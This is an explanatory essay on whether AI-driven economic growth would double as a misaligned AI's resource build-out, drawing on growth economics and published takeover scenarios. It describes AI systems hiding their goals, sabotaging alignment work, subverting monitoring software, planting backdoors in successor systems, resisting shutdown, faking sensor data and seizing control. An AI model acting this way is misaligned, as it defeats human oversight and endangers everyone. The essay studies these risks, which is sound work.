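# AI-driven economic growth as the build-out of a misaligned AI's resource base

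## What is the claim, and what does it oppose?

The one-process claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous through the same process that makes people richer. It concerns a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers and users want. The chips, power plants, robots and automated factories behind an economic boom are also what such an AI would later need for itself, so prosperity and the build-out (the physical expansion of this equipment) are the same process. On this view, the AI does not have to choose between serving people and gathering power, at least for a time, although one might expect it to. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made the argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and AI 2027, a forecast in the form of a story, depicts it. The section "How do the published scenarios tell it?" covers both.

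The claim is that if a very capable AI had goals of its own, economic growth would serve them. This doesn't imply that AI systems are or will be misaligned, so someone who thinks misalignment improbable can accept it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 found that some experts consider a loss of human control over AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter. The report also states that misalignment would make loss of control more likely.

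### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Even an AI whose goal is to prove theorems or win at chess would have a use for a power plant, according to an argument based on instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach almost any further goal, as money does for people. Here, an agent "wants" something if it picks actions that tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

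In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect their own existence and acquire resources, unless somebody deliberately counteracted these tendencies. In a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it will resist being switched off. It will also try to get more space, time, free energy and matter, because these would help it with chess, as they would with nearly anything, and nothing in the goal of playing chess gives it a reason to care who suffers in the process.

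The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and carried it into his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He paired it with a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Even an AI with a modest goal may have a use for more resources. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it can always spend a little more on checking that it has 32. But Bostrom made an exception for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn raw materials into useful infrastructure. Such an agent may do best to leave them alone. A build-out, which people would pay for, would remove that exception.

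Not everyone accepts that an agent's goals would lead it to seek resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He found that rationality biases such an agent towards some choices, such as those that preserve its desires, but he would not give better than even odds that it makes choices that help it acquire resources. This weakens claims about all possible minds more than claims about the AI systems that companies would actually build. Companies want systems that carry out long, ambitious projects, which involve many choices, and resources improve an agent's position for later choices. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, adds that people may deliberately train AI systems to acquire resources where this makes the systems better at valuable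 work.

### Why the AI would need people at first

For now, AI systems run on chips that people make, house, cool and power. In a January 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR described the point at which that dependence would end. She uses "self-sufficient AI population" to mean a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. If every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

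To keep running without people, AI systems would have to repair the grid and the buildings that house their chips. They can't yet do this, so an AI that turned on people today would lose its electricity. To multiply, once better software brought no further gains, AI systems would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips with lithography machines, and build data centres and power stations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra thinks AI will more likely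 than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty.

### Eating the harvest or sowing it

The remaining ideas come from economics, and a farm can illustrate them. People use consumer goods directly and use capital goods to make other goods. A sack of grain can be either, since the farmer may eat it or sow it. Suppose he harvests 100 sacks, and every sack he sows yields five the next year. If he eats 80 and sows 20 each year, the harvest stays at 100. His savings rate, the share of output he puts into new capital instead of consuming, is 20%. If he raises it to 30%, he eats only 70 sacks this year, but next year he harvests 150 and eats 105. As long as he has enough land and labor, he will eat more in every later year than he would have at the 20% rate.

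Modern economies are short of workers. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* similarly puts private investment at about 18% of US output. Robots and AI chips would change this because they are capital goods that also do the work, and an economy could manufacture more of them. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to people.

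Now suppose that somebody intends to seize the farm in ten years. He doesn't object to the farmer growing more grain, because he wants the farm to be as big as possible when he takes it. Until then he might work on it cheerfully and well. At most the two would disagree about how much grain to sow, since the farmer also wants to eat some of it. In the one-process claim, the misaligned AI is in the thief's position. The section "Why would an AI with other goals want the same growth as people?" explains the turnpike theorem, a result about the fastest path to almost any final mix of goods, which bears on how far the AI's preferred route and people's would coincide.

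### The five premises

The claim needs five things to be true.

1. The AI needs a large physical base. Its goals, whatever they are, call for far more chips, energy and machinery than it could reach at the start. (See "Why would an AI with other goals want the same growth as people?")
2. Growth builds that base. An AI-driven boom produces robots, power and factories in quantity, and not just better software or cheaper services. (See "How fast could an automated economy copy itself?" and, for the evidence so far, "Do build-out and prosperity go together in the boom of 2025 and 2026?")
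3. People want the growth for their own reasons. They would pay for it, permit it and press for more without any trickery on the AI's part. (See "How much of the growth would reach ordinary people?")
4. The AI could later command what people had built, whoever held the title deeds. (See "When would human-owned factories become an AI's own resource base?")
5. The AI would rather wait than act early. It expects more from a large resource base later than from a small one now, even after it allows for the chance that people will discover its goals or replace it in the meantime. (See "Would a misaligned AI wait for the build-out?")

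The argument needs each premise for a different reason. If growth came without much machinery, or people did not want it, there would be hardly any shared process. If the AI could never command the factories, the boom would be an ordinary one. If the AI would not wait, people might face an attempt at takeover (AI systems gaining power over society that people can no longer take back) before they had seen much of the prosperity. Even if all five premises hold, people can still choose to accept some kinds of build-out and refuse others, as discussed in "Could people keep the growth and hold back the dangerous part?"

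If the premises are true, a misaligned AI would behave much like an aligned one during the boom, because both would have reason to build, to be useful and to be pleasant. Good conduct would then be poor evidence of good goals. Bostrom noted in 2012 that an AI that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi might promote human welfare if its circumstances made that the best way to get more decimals. It would stop once that was no longer the best way.

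### The rival picture

In the older and bleaker picture, no process serves both the AI and people. Any resource that an AI uses for people is unavailable for its own aims, so an AI that does not care about people will use nothing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends this view in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He is responding to people who expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to leave the Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of resources. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. For an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors, sparing that light would be like the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving a stranger $77 of his $170 billion, which he does not do even though the sum is trivial to him.

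The natural reply is that people could trade for the sunlight they need. Economists since Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's worked example, the more productive country saves one hour of labour out of 26, and the less productive one saves five out of 50. But the theorem assumes that both parties continue to exist, and it does not show that a person's work is worth more than the land and energy needed to keep that person alive. The standard warning is horses, which had useful work until engines did it more cheaply. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, extends the point to AI systems that do want something from humans. People's demand for eggs led to factory farms, and an AI's use for people would not by itself lead it to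 keep them free, healthy and happy.

Thompson's paper is the best answer to this from economics, partly because it concedes so much. He defines misalignment as giving zero weight to human welfare, and imagines an AI that wants zinc for paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can either trade for it or steal it. The AI gets *E* from trade, *S* from a theft that goes unpunished and −*P* from a theft that people punish, with *S* > *E* > −*P*. If people lose less by punishing the theft than they lose from the theft itself, they will punish it, and the AI will expect this and trade.

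Thompson then weakens the human side. If people cannot punish an AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, competition restrains it. If they cannot move either, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, because taking everything would reduce future output. If the AI also has no long-term stake in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to subsist unless it pays in advance. Human welfare falls at each step, and the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, cannot leave, and face an AI with no long-term stake in them.

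The weak point in Thompson's argument is that the AI holds back because human output, such as zinc, is worth having, which might not be true in a fully automated economy. Binder's automated sector needs no human labour and no inputs from the rest of the economy. An AI that controlled such a sector would not need human output, so Yudkowsky's arithmetic would apply to it.

The rival picture holds only if the AI can get whatever people supply more cheaply without them, and competes with them for something scarce, such as land or electricity. The one-process claim holds only if people still contribute something the AI cannot easily replace, whether labour, know-how or permission, and their cooperation speeds up the build-out by more than their consumption slows it down. Some conflict remains even then, because electricity used to heat a house cannot also be used to smelt steel. Over a period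 of years, that is a disagreement about the savings rate, which is far milder than one about whether people should have any sunlight.

Both pictures could be true of the same AI at different times, and the change may come before the AI could do without people altogether. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. She focuses on how many people the AI systems need. While they need millions, they need something close to a functioning society, but once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough.

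## How do the published scenarios tell it?

Several writers have turned the one-process claim, or something close to it, into a story with dates and machines. Such a scenario illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence that the mechanism will operate. Detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as told, because each added event is one more thing that has to happen. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that a vague forecast has a better chance of being right but a detailed one gives other people something definite to dispute. Detail also makes it easier to check whether the steps fit together and which assumptions they need.

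### Shulman's two takeovers

In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Carl Shulman used a chess comparison to explain why it makes sense to describe a takeover at all. Nobody can predict the exact moves by which a much stronger player will win, but one can predict that the player will first build up a good position and later turn it into captures. In Shulman's account, the AI builds up its position first in software and then in machinery.

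People lose control early and do not notice. Every tool they have for monitoring and correcting an AI is a program on a computer, including the one that adjusts the AI after feedback and any lie detector researchers may invent. A capable enough AI could hack the servers it runs on. If its developers asked it to design the software for the next generation of AI systems, it could leave weak points in it. After that, the monitoring would show good results whatever the AI did.

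What happens next depends on whether the AI moves early or waits. An AI that moved early would have little physical equipment, so it would rely on cyberattacks, threats of mass killing and bargains with governments, which take more knowledge than machinery. It would still need a build-out, so it might use the threats to make governments stand aside while it built robots, or offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind in AI in return for sites and workers. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman replied that a government might accept for fear that another would do so first. Whether the AI used threats or bargains, ordinary people would see little prosperity before the takeover.

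An AI that waited would do nothing openly hostile. People would go on building chip factories, computers and robots, believing they had solved the alignment problem, until the automated hardware dwarfed everything under direct human control. The takeover could then consist of a largely automated military ignoring an order from its government.

Shulman argues that people would authorise machines on that scale partly for the growth and the medical advances that came with it, but mainly because the great powers distrust each other. All of them would prefer that no AI overthrew them. But industry that grows this fast can soon produce weapons in overwhelming numbers, so a country that sat out the expansion would be helpless against one that did not. A country with a lead of a year or two could put off building anything dangerous. Once its rivals caught up, it would lose that option, and each side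 might take the risk because it expected the other to. Refusing to build an army would not help much, since AI systems would also run the factories.

Patel objected that nobody would give one AI control of every robot. Shulman answered that the mistake had come earlier, when AI systems designed the robots' software and made sure it was vulnerable. Patel then cited Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, who explained in his Turing Award lecture how a programmer could plant a secret login that was very hard to find. Since one human could do this, a team of superhuman programmers might be able to do much more.

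This answer depends on the strongest assumption in Shulman's story, which is that by this stage either AI systems hostile to people have subverted all the others, or all AI systems want a takeover and act together. If even a few capable systems stayed loyal, people could use them to inspect the robots' software. Shulman argues that the systems might act together because developers train many of them in similar ways and so may give them similar goals.

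### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario has one beginning and two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027 and the rest of AI research later that year. Its model Agent-4 has its own goals, and researchers find signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been sabotaging them. But the leading Chinese developer is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, which leads to the "race" ending.

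**Late 2027.** Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. It does not try to escape. Lifland told AXRP that an escaped AI would have few chips and might alert people to the danger, whereas one that stays inside can expect the company, and then the government, to let it make their decisions because it makes them so well. In the story, people last have a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, during an optimistic holiday season.

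**2028.** OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. Many people lose their jobs, but the government manages the change so skilfully that they are happy to go, and new medicines arrive every week. Agent-5 also persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing about America. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the authorities waive red tape and an AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers arrive for the high pay and take their instructions from Agent-5 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most of it makes more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. (The section "How fast could an automated economy copy itself?" examines the growth rates.)

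In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with one that they believe will serve both. The new system is actually a compromise between the two misaligned ones. The zones spread around the world. Most people either pretend to work or live on a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures, and poverty has ended. Some people are still suspicious but can't point to any harm, and the others grow more trusting with each week that passes quietly.

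By 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. That year it gets permission to expand into places where people live, and for about three months it builds around them. Then the AI kills almost everyone and carries on building, first on Earth and then in space.

This partly fits the claim that people would want the growth without any trickery. The investors, workers and patients all get what they want. The zones are a less clear case, since they exist partly because two AI systems frightened two militaries. Kokotajlo and his co-authors suggest that the AI had little persuading to do, because the people in charge wanted to deploy it anyway. If so, the lobbying changed the speed of the build-out more than its direction.

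The AI is already in control by the end of 2027, before the zones exist, and it needs the factories only so that it can do without people. Lifland explained the long wait by saying that the AI wants to be extremely sure its base is self-sufficient. He granted that being so certain of its control and so uncertain of its base would be "a bit of a weird combination", and that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. The section "Would a misaligned AI wait for the build-out?" gives the reasons on each side. Lifland also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%, because keeping people alive would slow its construction only a little.

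In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence is loyal to a small committee of officials and executives. This ending also brings rapid growth and prosperity, so for a year or two a citizen could hardly tell from everyday life which ending was under way. That resemblance is an assumption that Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote into the scenario, not a finding. The same team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, about a slower route. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it, and the section "Could people keep the growth and hold back the dangerous part?" discusses it.

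### How the dates have held up

On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings, saying they did not know when anyone would build AI this powerful. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of it being built, were somewhat later.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. Their forecasts for what comes next have nonetheless moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for one milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all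 its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the story. They all came to think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

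These forecasts are about AI research. The claim that economic growth and the AI's resource build-out are one process depends on the story's events in 2028 and 2029, when the robots and factories multiply, and rapid early progress in software does not show that machinery would follow at the speed described. The forecasts also do not bear on whether the AI would be misaligned. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote misalignment into the story mostly because it was their median view at the outset, and that they gave the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

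### Stories without a schemer

The waiting AI in Shulman's account and the one in AI 2027 both conceal their goals. Two stories from 2021 reach a similar end without any such AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined an economy in which people train AI systems on results they can check, such as whether the money in an account grows, a product sells, or a city stays safe in war games. Factories, power plants and warehouses go up everywhere. At first people understand the boom and earn a great deal from it. Later they can no longer evaluate a factory design or an investment plan, so they judge it only by its results.

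Small things go wrong, and people correct them. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after finding a way to fake the messages coming out of it. People respond by adding sensors and audits and penalising every fraud they discover. From this, the AI systems learn to make sure no sign of trouble ever appears.

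By then most of the new industry supports further construction, several steps removed from anything people use. Many people find this frightening, but stopping would mean falling behind China militarily unless China stopped too, and meanwhile people are healthier and have better homes. In the end, machines seize the sensors and data centres and feed them data showing that everything is perfect, forever, and anyone who might interfere is dead or powerless.

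Christiano thought his story made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he placed it around the tenth to twentieth percentile on each count. When a reader asked why some inspection system would not expose the plot to earn a reward, he answered that humans would not understand the plans even if every catch were pointed out. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view. He thought a variant in which the AI has a hidden goal and behaves well to gain power would go similarly but usually end sooner.

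Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a failure for which no single person or machine is to blame. Companies automate their management and then everything else, because those that do outcompete the rest. They trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Shareholders do well for some time. But the companies aim at production, and they gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

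In the discussion under the post, a critic asked at what point an automated firm that really served its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. The owners would presumably want drinkable water, and each firm's AI would be doing what its owners wanted. The best reply is that a firm can serve its owners faithfully and still do harm, as a fishing fleet does when it takes too many fish because other fleets will take them otherwise. The reply is sound economics, but it also requires governments to fail, since regulation has often dealt with this kind of problem. Either governments must be unable to keep up with the automated economy, or their own AI advisers must be misaligned.

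Christiano's and Critch's stories matter for the one-process claim because they remove its most doubtful premise, that a misaligned AI would wait before acting. If a misaligned AI would always act early, Shulman's second version and the race ending would fail, but these two stories would not be affected. In them, however, no AI has been counting on the new industry as a resource base. People lose control of the industry because it grows faster than their ability to understand or govern it.

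### A story with hardly any boom

Growth plays a much smaller part in the story told in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes its developer's control while the economy still looks much as it does today. It then causes an epidemic, and people turn to AI and robots to replace the workers they have lost. They want the build-out in order to recover from the disaster, and they have not had years of rising incomes beforehand.

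Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know the path to a takeover, and they think the ending is much easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. Their book doesn't contradict the one-process claim, but it shows that people can expect a takeover without expecting a golden age first.

### The British government's version

The stories above come from researchers who have long argued with one another, and Christiano credited a wider group with gradually refining stories like his. Their agreement therefore counts for less than the same number of independent opinions would. For the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials instead chose six uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far nations cooperate, and combined them with experts' help into five contrasting futures so that departments could test their policies.

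In the fifth scenario, called "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The executive summary lists substantial economic growth alongside severe risks from misaligned systems, widespread job losses and a race in which safety comes second. It does not describe the growth as leading to these dangers, or the reverse.

The third scenario, "Augmented Growth", also has an economic boom, but AI only matches most people at most cognitive tasks, international standards keep systems mostly secure, and people stay involved in most decisions. On this view, growth does not have to bring danger, at least while AI is less capable. The Government Office for Science does not present any of the five scenarios as a prediction or give them probabilities. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can consider what their policies would change.

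| Scenario | Who steers the growth | What people see | When people lose control | What the build-out is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, waiting version | People give the orders, but AI systems have subverted the software | Good news, new industry, a stronger military | Before most of the build-out | Power to ignore human orders |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | An AI planner in special zones | Cures, luxury incomes, peace | Around the end of 2027 | Doing without people, then space |
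| Christiano | Firms and states, through AI they cannot evaluate | Better homes and health, some unease | Gradually, during the build-out | More industry, and results that look good |
| Critch | Competition between automated companies | Profits, then shortages | Gradually, during the build-out | Production |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An escaped AI, out of sight | An epidemic, then robots replacing workers | Before any boom | The AI's own goals |
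| UK "Take-Off" (summary) | Companies and countries in a race | Growth and heavy job losses | Severe risk, no takeover described | People's own economic and strategic aims |

The fourth column matters most for anyone hoping to intervene. In scenarios where an AI conceals its goals and waits, people lose control of the software before they build the factories. A slower build-out would not have stopped Agent-5 from capturing the government, though it would have kept Agent-5 dependent on human workers for longer. In Christiano's and Critch's stories, the build-out itself defeats people, and each year of slower growth would give them another year in which they could still follow what the machines were doing.

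## Why would an AI with other goals want the same growth as people?

In several published scenarios, an AI with alien goals spends years building the power plants and robot factories that its owners also want. Growth economics gives a reason to expect this. If a goal is distant and takes a lot of equipment, the quickest way to reach it is usually to spend most of the time making equipment that makes more equipment. Which equipment multiplies fastest depends on the technology and hardly at all on the goal.

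### One kind of machine

The simplest case has a single kind of machine, which can either build copies of itself or make some final good. When all the machines build copies, their number grows at a rate of 0.7 a year, so it doubles roughly every twelve months. (The section "How fast could an automated economy copy itself?" examines whether such a rate is realistic.) A machine that makes the final good produces *c* units a year. The owner starts with one machine and wants as many units as possible by the end of year 10, no matter when in those ten years they are made.

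Suppose *s* years remain. A machine that makes the good from now on will produce *cs* units by the end. If it first spends a short time *dt* copying itself, it gives up *c dt* units and adds 0.7 *dt* machines, each of which can also produce about *cs* units. Copying increases total output as long as 0.7*cs* is greater than *c*, or when *s* is greater than 1/0.7, about 1.43 years. The owner should therefore build only machines until about 1.43 years before the end, and then make only the good.

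By then, 8.57 years in, he has *e*^(0.7 × 8.57) = *e*^6, or about 403 machines, which make about 576*c* units in the remaining time. If he had used his one machine to make the good from the first day and never copied it, he would have ended with 10*c*. If he had kept half of his machines on each task throughout, he would have ended with about 46*c*.

The condition for switching does not depend on *c*, so the date is the same whether the good is shoes, data centres or telescopes. People who wanted shoes and an AI that wanted telescopes could therefore agree on how to run the machines for eight and a half years. After that they would disagree completely, with 403 machines at stake instead of one.

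The example assumes its machines can do anything, but a real robot factory can't switch to polishing telescope mirrors overnight. With many kinds of equipment, it isn't obvious that there is a single best thing to build in the meantime.

### Many kinds of machine

The mathematician John von Neumann presented a model of a growing economy to a Princeton seminar in the winter of 1932. The English version, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, appeared in 1945 (von Neumann, 1945). In the model, industries make their goods from one another's goods, often in a circle, as when steelworks need machines and machine makers need steel.

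Each process *i*, run for a year at its standard size, uses up a quantity *a*ᵢⱼ of each good *j* and yields a quantity *b*ᵢⱼ. A machine that survives the year counts as an input when new and as an output when a year older. If *x*ᵢ is the scale at which process *i* runs, the whole economy can grow by a factor α every year, with its proportions unchanged, provided that for every good

α Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ ≤ Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ.

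This year's output of each good has to cover what next year's larger economy will use. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, that the growth factor α has only one possible value, and that no other plan lets the whole economy expand faster in fixed proportions.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. An economy has only robots and power plants, and makes both out of both.

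| To have one of these next year | Robots used this year | Power plants used this year |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Power plant | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose it starts with 200 robots and 100 power plants. Producing 400 robots for next year takes 160 robots and 40 plants, and producing 200 plants takes the remaining 40 robots and 60 plants. Both stocks therefore double, and they will double again every year as long as the mix stays at two robots to one plant.

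Multiplying the pair (200, 100) by the table gives (100, 50), the same pair halved. Mathematicians call a list of numbers that a table only stretches or shrinks an eigenvector, and the amount of stretching its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is ½, so the economy can grow by a factor of 2. A table like this one has only one eigenvector whose entries are all positive, so there is only one mix at which everything can grow together.

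Other mixes cause problems. An economy with 300 robots and 100 plants could use everything it had to reach 700 robots in a year, but it would still have 100 plants. After that, it could not increase either stock without reducing the other, and 400 of its robots would sit idle because they had no power.

Von Neumann's model also has prices. If a robot and a power plant sell for the same amount, making either one takes inputs worth half its price, so money put into making them doubles in a year. The rate of return equals the rate of growth, and von Neumann proved that this holds in general. Processes that lose money at these prices stay unused, and goods in surplus are free.

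Binder's estimates for the United States use the same idea. He writes each industry's output as the sum of the goods other industries use up, the replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. If everything grows at one rate *g*, called the von Neumann growth rate, this gives (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*. Here *x* lists the size of each industry, and the tables *A*, *D* and *B* list the materials, replacements and equipment needed per unit of output.

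Von Neumann's model assumes that labour, like every other natural factor, can expand without limit. No real economy has met this condition, but one would come much closer if its factories could make robots that do people's work. The model also assumes that people consume only what workers need to live and that the economy reinvests the rest. Food is therefore only an input to labour, and if robots replaced the workers, the fastest-growing mix of goods would include no food.

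### The turnpike theorem

The mix of goods that lets an economy grow fastest is useful even to someone who ultimately wants a different mix. Paul Samuelson conjectured this in a 1949 RAND Corporation memorandum, and Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow published the result in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). In their problem, a planner starts with certain stocks and wants as many goods as possible, in chosen proportions, at a chosen date. If that date is far enough away, the best plan keeps the economy as close as one likes to the fastest-growing mix, which von Neumann had described, for all but a small part of the time.

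The name comes from "turnpike", an old American word for a toll road. A driver between two distant towns goes out of his way to join the turnpike and leaves it near his destination. If the towns are close together, he takes the back roads.

Dorfman and his co-authors proved only a limited case, for two sectors and for plans that stay near the fast mix, and their proof had a gap. Roy Radner gave a proof for many goods in 1961, and his reasoning is short enough to follow here. Value all the goods at von Neumann's prices. In the economy of robots and power plants, where both cost the same, the total value is simply the number of robots and plants together. No plan can more than double it in a year, because each new item uses up half an item. Radner assumed that every mix other than von Neumann's falls short of the maximum by at least some fixed share. (In the example the loss can arrive a year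 late, as it did for the 300 robots.)

Suppose each year away from the fast mix loses 10% of the achievable value. Joining the fast mix at the start and leaving it at the end also causes a one-time loss. If a planner who goes straight to the fast mix, scrapping whatever doesn't fit, ends with a quarter of the greatest conceivable value, the best plan must do at least as well. Fourteen years of 10% losses would leave less than a quarter, so the best plan can spend at most thirteen years away from the fast mix, whether it runs for 20 years or 200.

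McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976) used the same method for economies whose technology and tastes change over time, though it still assumed that the planner faces no uncertainty. According to Khan and Piazza's *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (2009), McKenzie also distinguished three results that are all called turnpikes. In the first, which was Samuelson's original idea, plans that begin and end with different stocks run close together in their middle years. In the second, plans with no end date draw together in the distant future. In the third, the "early turnpike", plans that begin with the same stocks but aim at different final stocks run close together in their early years. The one-process claim needs this third result, because people and a misaligned AI would start from the same economy with different goals.

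The theorem holds under conditions that real economies meet only roughly. Doubling all the inputs must double the output, and no essential resource, such as land or good ore, may be both scarce and impossible to produce. New technology is less of a problem. In *A Twisted Turnpike*, Keeler (1970) found that even when production possibilities vary with time, the prices that go with different efficient plans converge under fairly mild conditions. Planners with different aims would then put nearly the same value on a new machine, even though the fastest mix was changing.

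### Binder's planner

Binder applies the theorem to an automated United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a planner who decides at every moment how much to invest in each of 71 industries, while still supplying people with the goods they consume today. For the fastest growth, the country now makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Binder holds that it hardly matters whether the planner wants to maximise "electricity output, or number of shoes". For any such goal, the best strategy is to invest first in the fastest-growing mix of industries and redirect production at the end.

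His calculation doesn't test whether a planner who wants shoes and a planner who wants electricity would choose the same investments. He relies on the theorem for that. He has to give the planner some objective, and he picks finishing with as much as possible of the fastest-growing mix, so the results show how quickly the economy could reach the turnpike. Repeating the calculation with different final goals would be a fair test, and it would show how many years before the end the plans begin to differ.

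The time it takes to reach the fast mix also matters, because moving to that mix is worthwhile only for a planner with a long enough horizon. Binder finds that the economy has largely reached it after its first doubling of energy output, which takes about two to four years in his main cases. A planner with a two-year horizon would not reach it.

The same model suggests that an AI seeking fast growth would gain little from tearing down existing property for materials while it still had to keep people supplied. Binder let the planner demolish buildings and equipment and reuse the materials. The country has about $50 trillion of such assets, most of it in industries far larger than fast growth requires, such as housing and retail. Yet demolition brought forward the growth of electricity supply by a few months at most, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the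 materials. Houses contain little that helps to build factories, and most other assets were needed to supply people, which the planner had to keep doing. The calculation doesn't show how much an AI would gain if it could stop supplying them.

### What the formal work on resource-seeking proves

The turnpike theorem assumes that the planner wants a large stock of something. In separate work, AI researchers have tried to prove that agents with many different goals would want resources.

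In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the universe as a set of regions. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each, and its actions may use up or produce resources. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe. It may also be indifferent to some regions, possibly including one full of people, so that nothing there matters to it for its own sake.

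Benson-Tilsen and Soares's key idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that needs some resources for a while but gives them all back and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If an agent has the spare resources for a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about, taking it leaves the agent no worse off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this is nearly true by definition, because extra resources can never do harm in their model.

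The agent gains from extra resources only if its best plan includes something it could not do without them. An agent that already has all it can use would have no preference between stripping the region and leaving it alone. The model assumes a single agent with a fixed goal in a known world, where no one can retaliate by surprise. Within those limits, it counters the expectation that an indifferent AI would ignore people, because indifference does not protect a region that contains useful resources.

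Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent would trade and cooperate with others only while that brought it more than taking their resources by force or other means. Their model covers both an AI that helps people build factories and an AI that seizes the factories, depending on which gains it more. This result fits the bleak picture, in which the AI takes people's resources, at least as well as it fits the claim that economic growth and the AI's build-out are one process.

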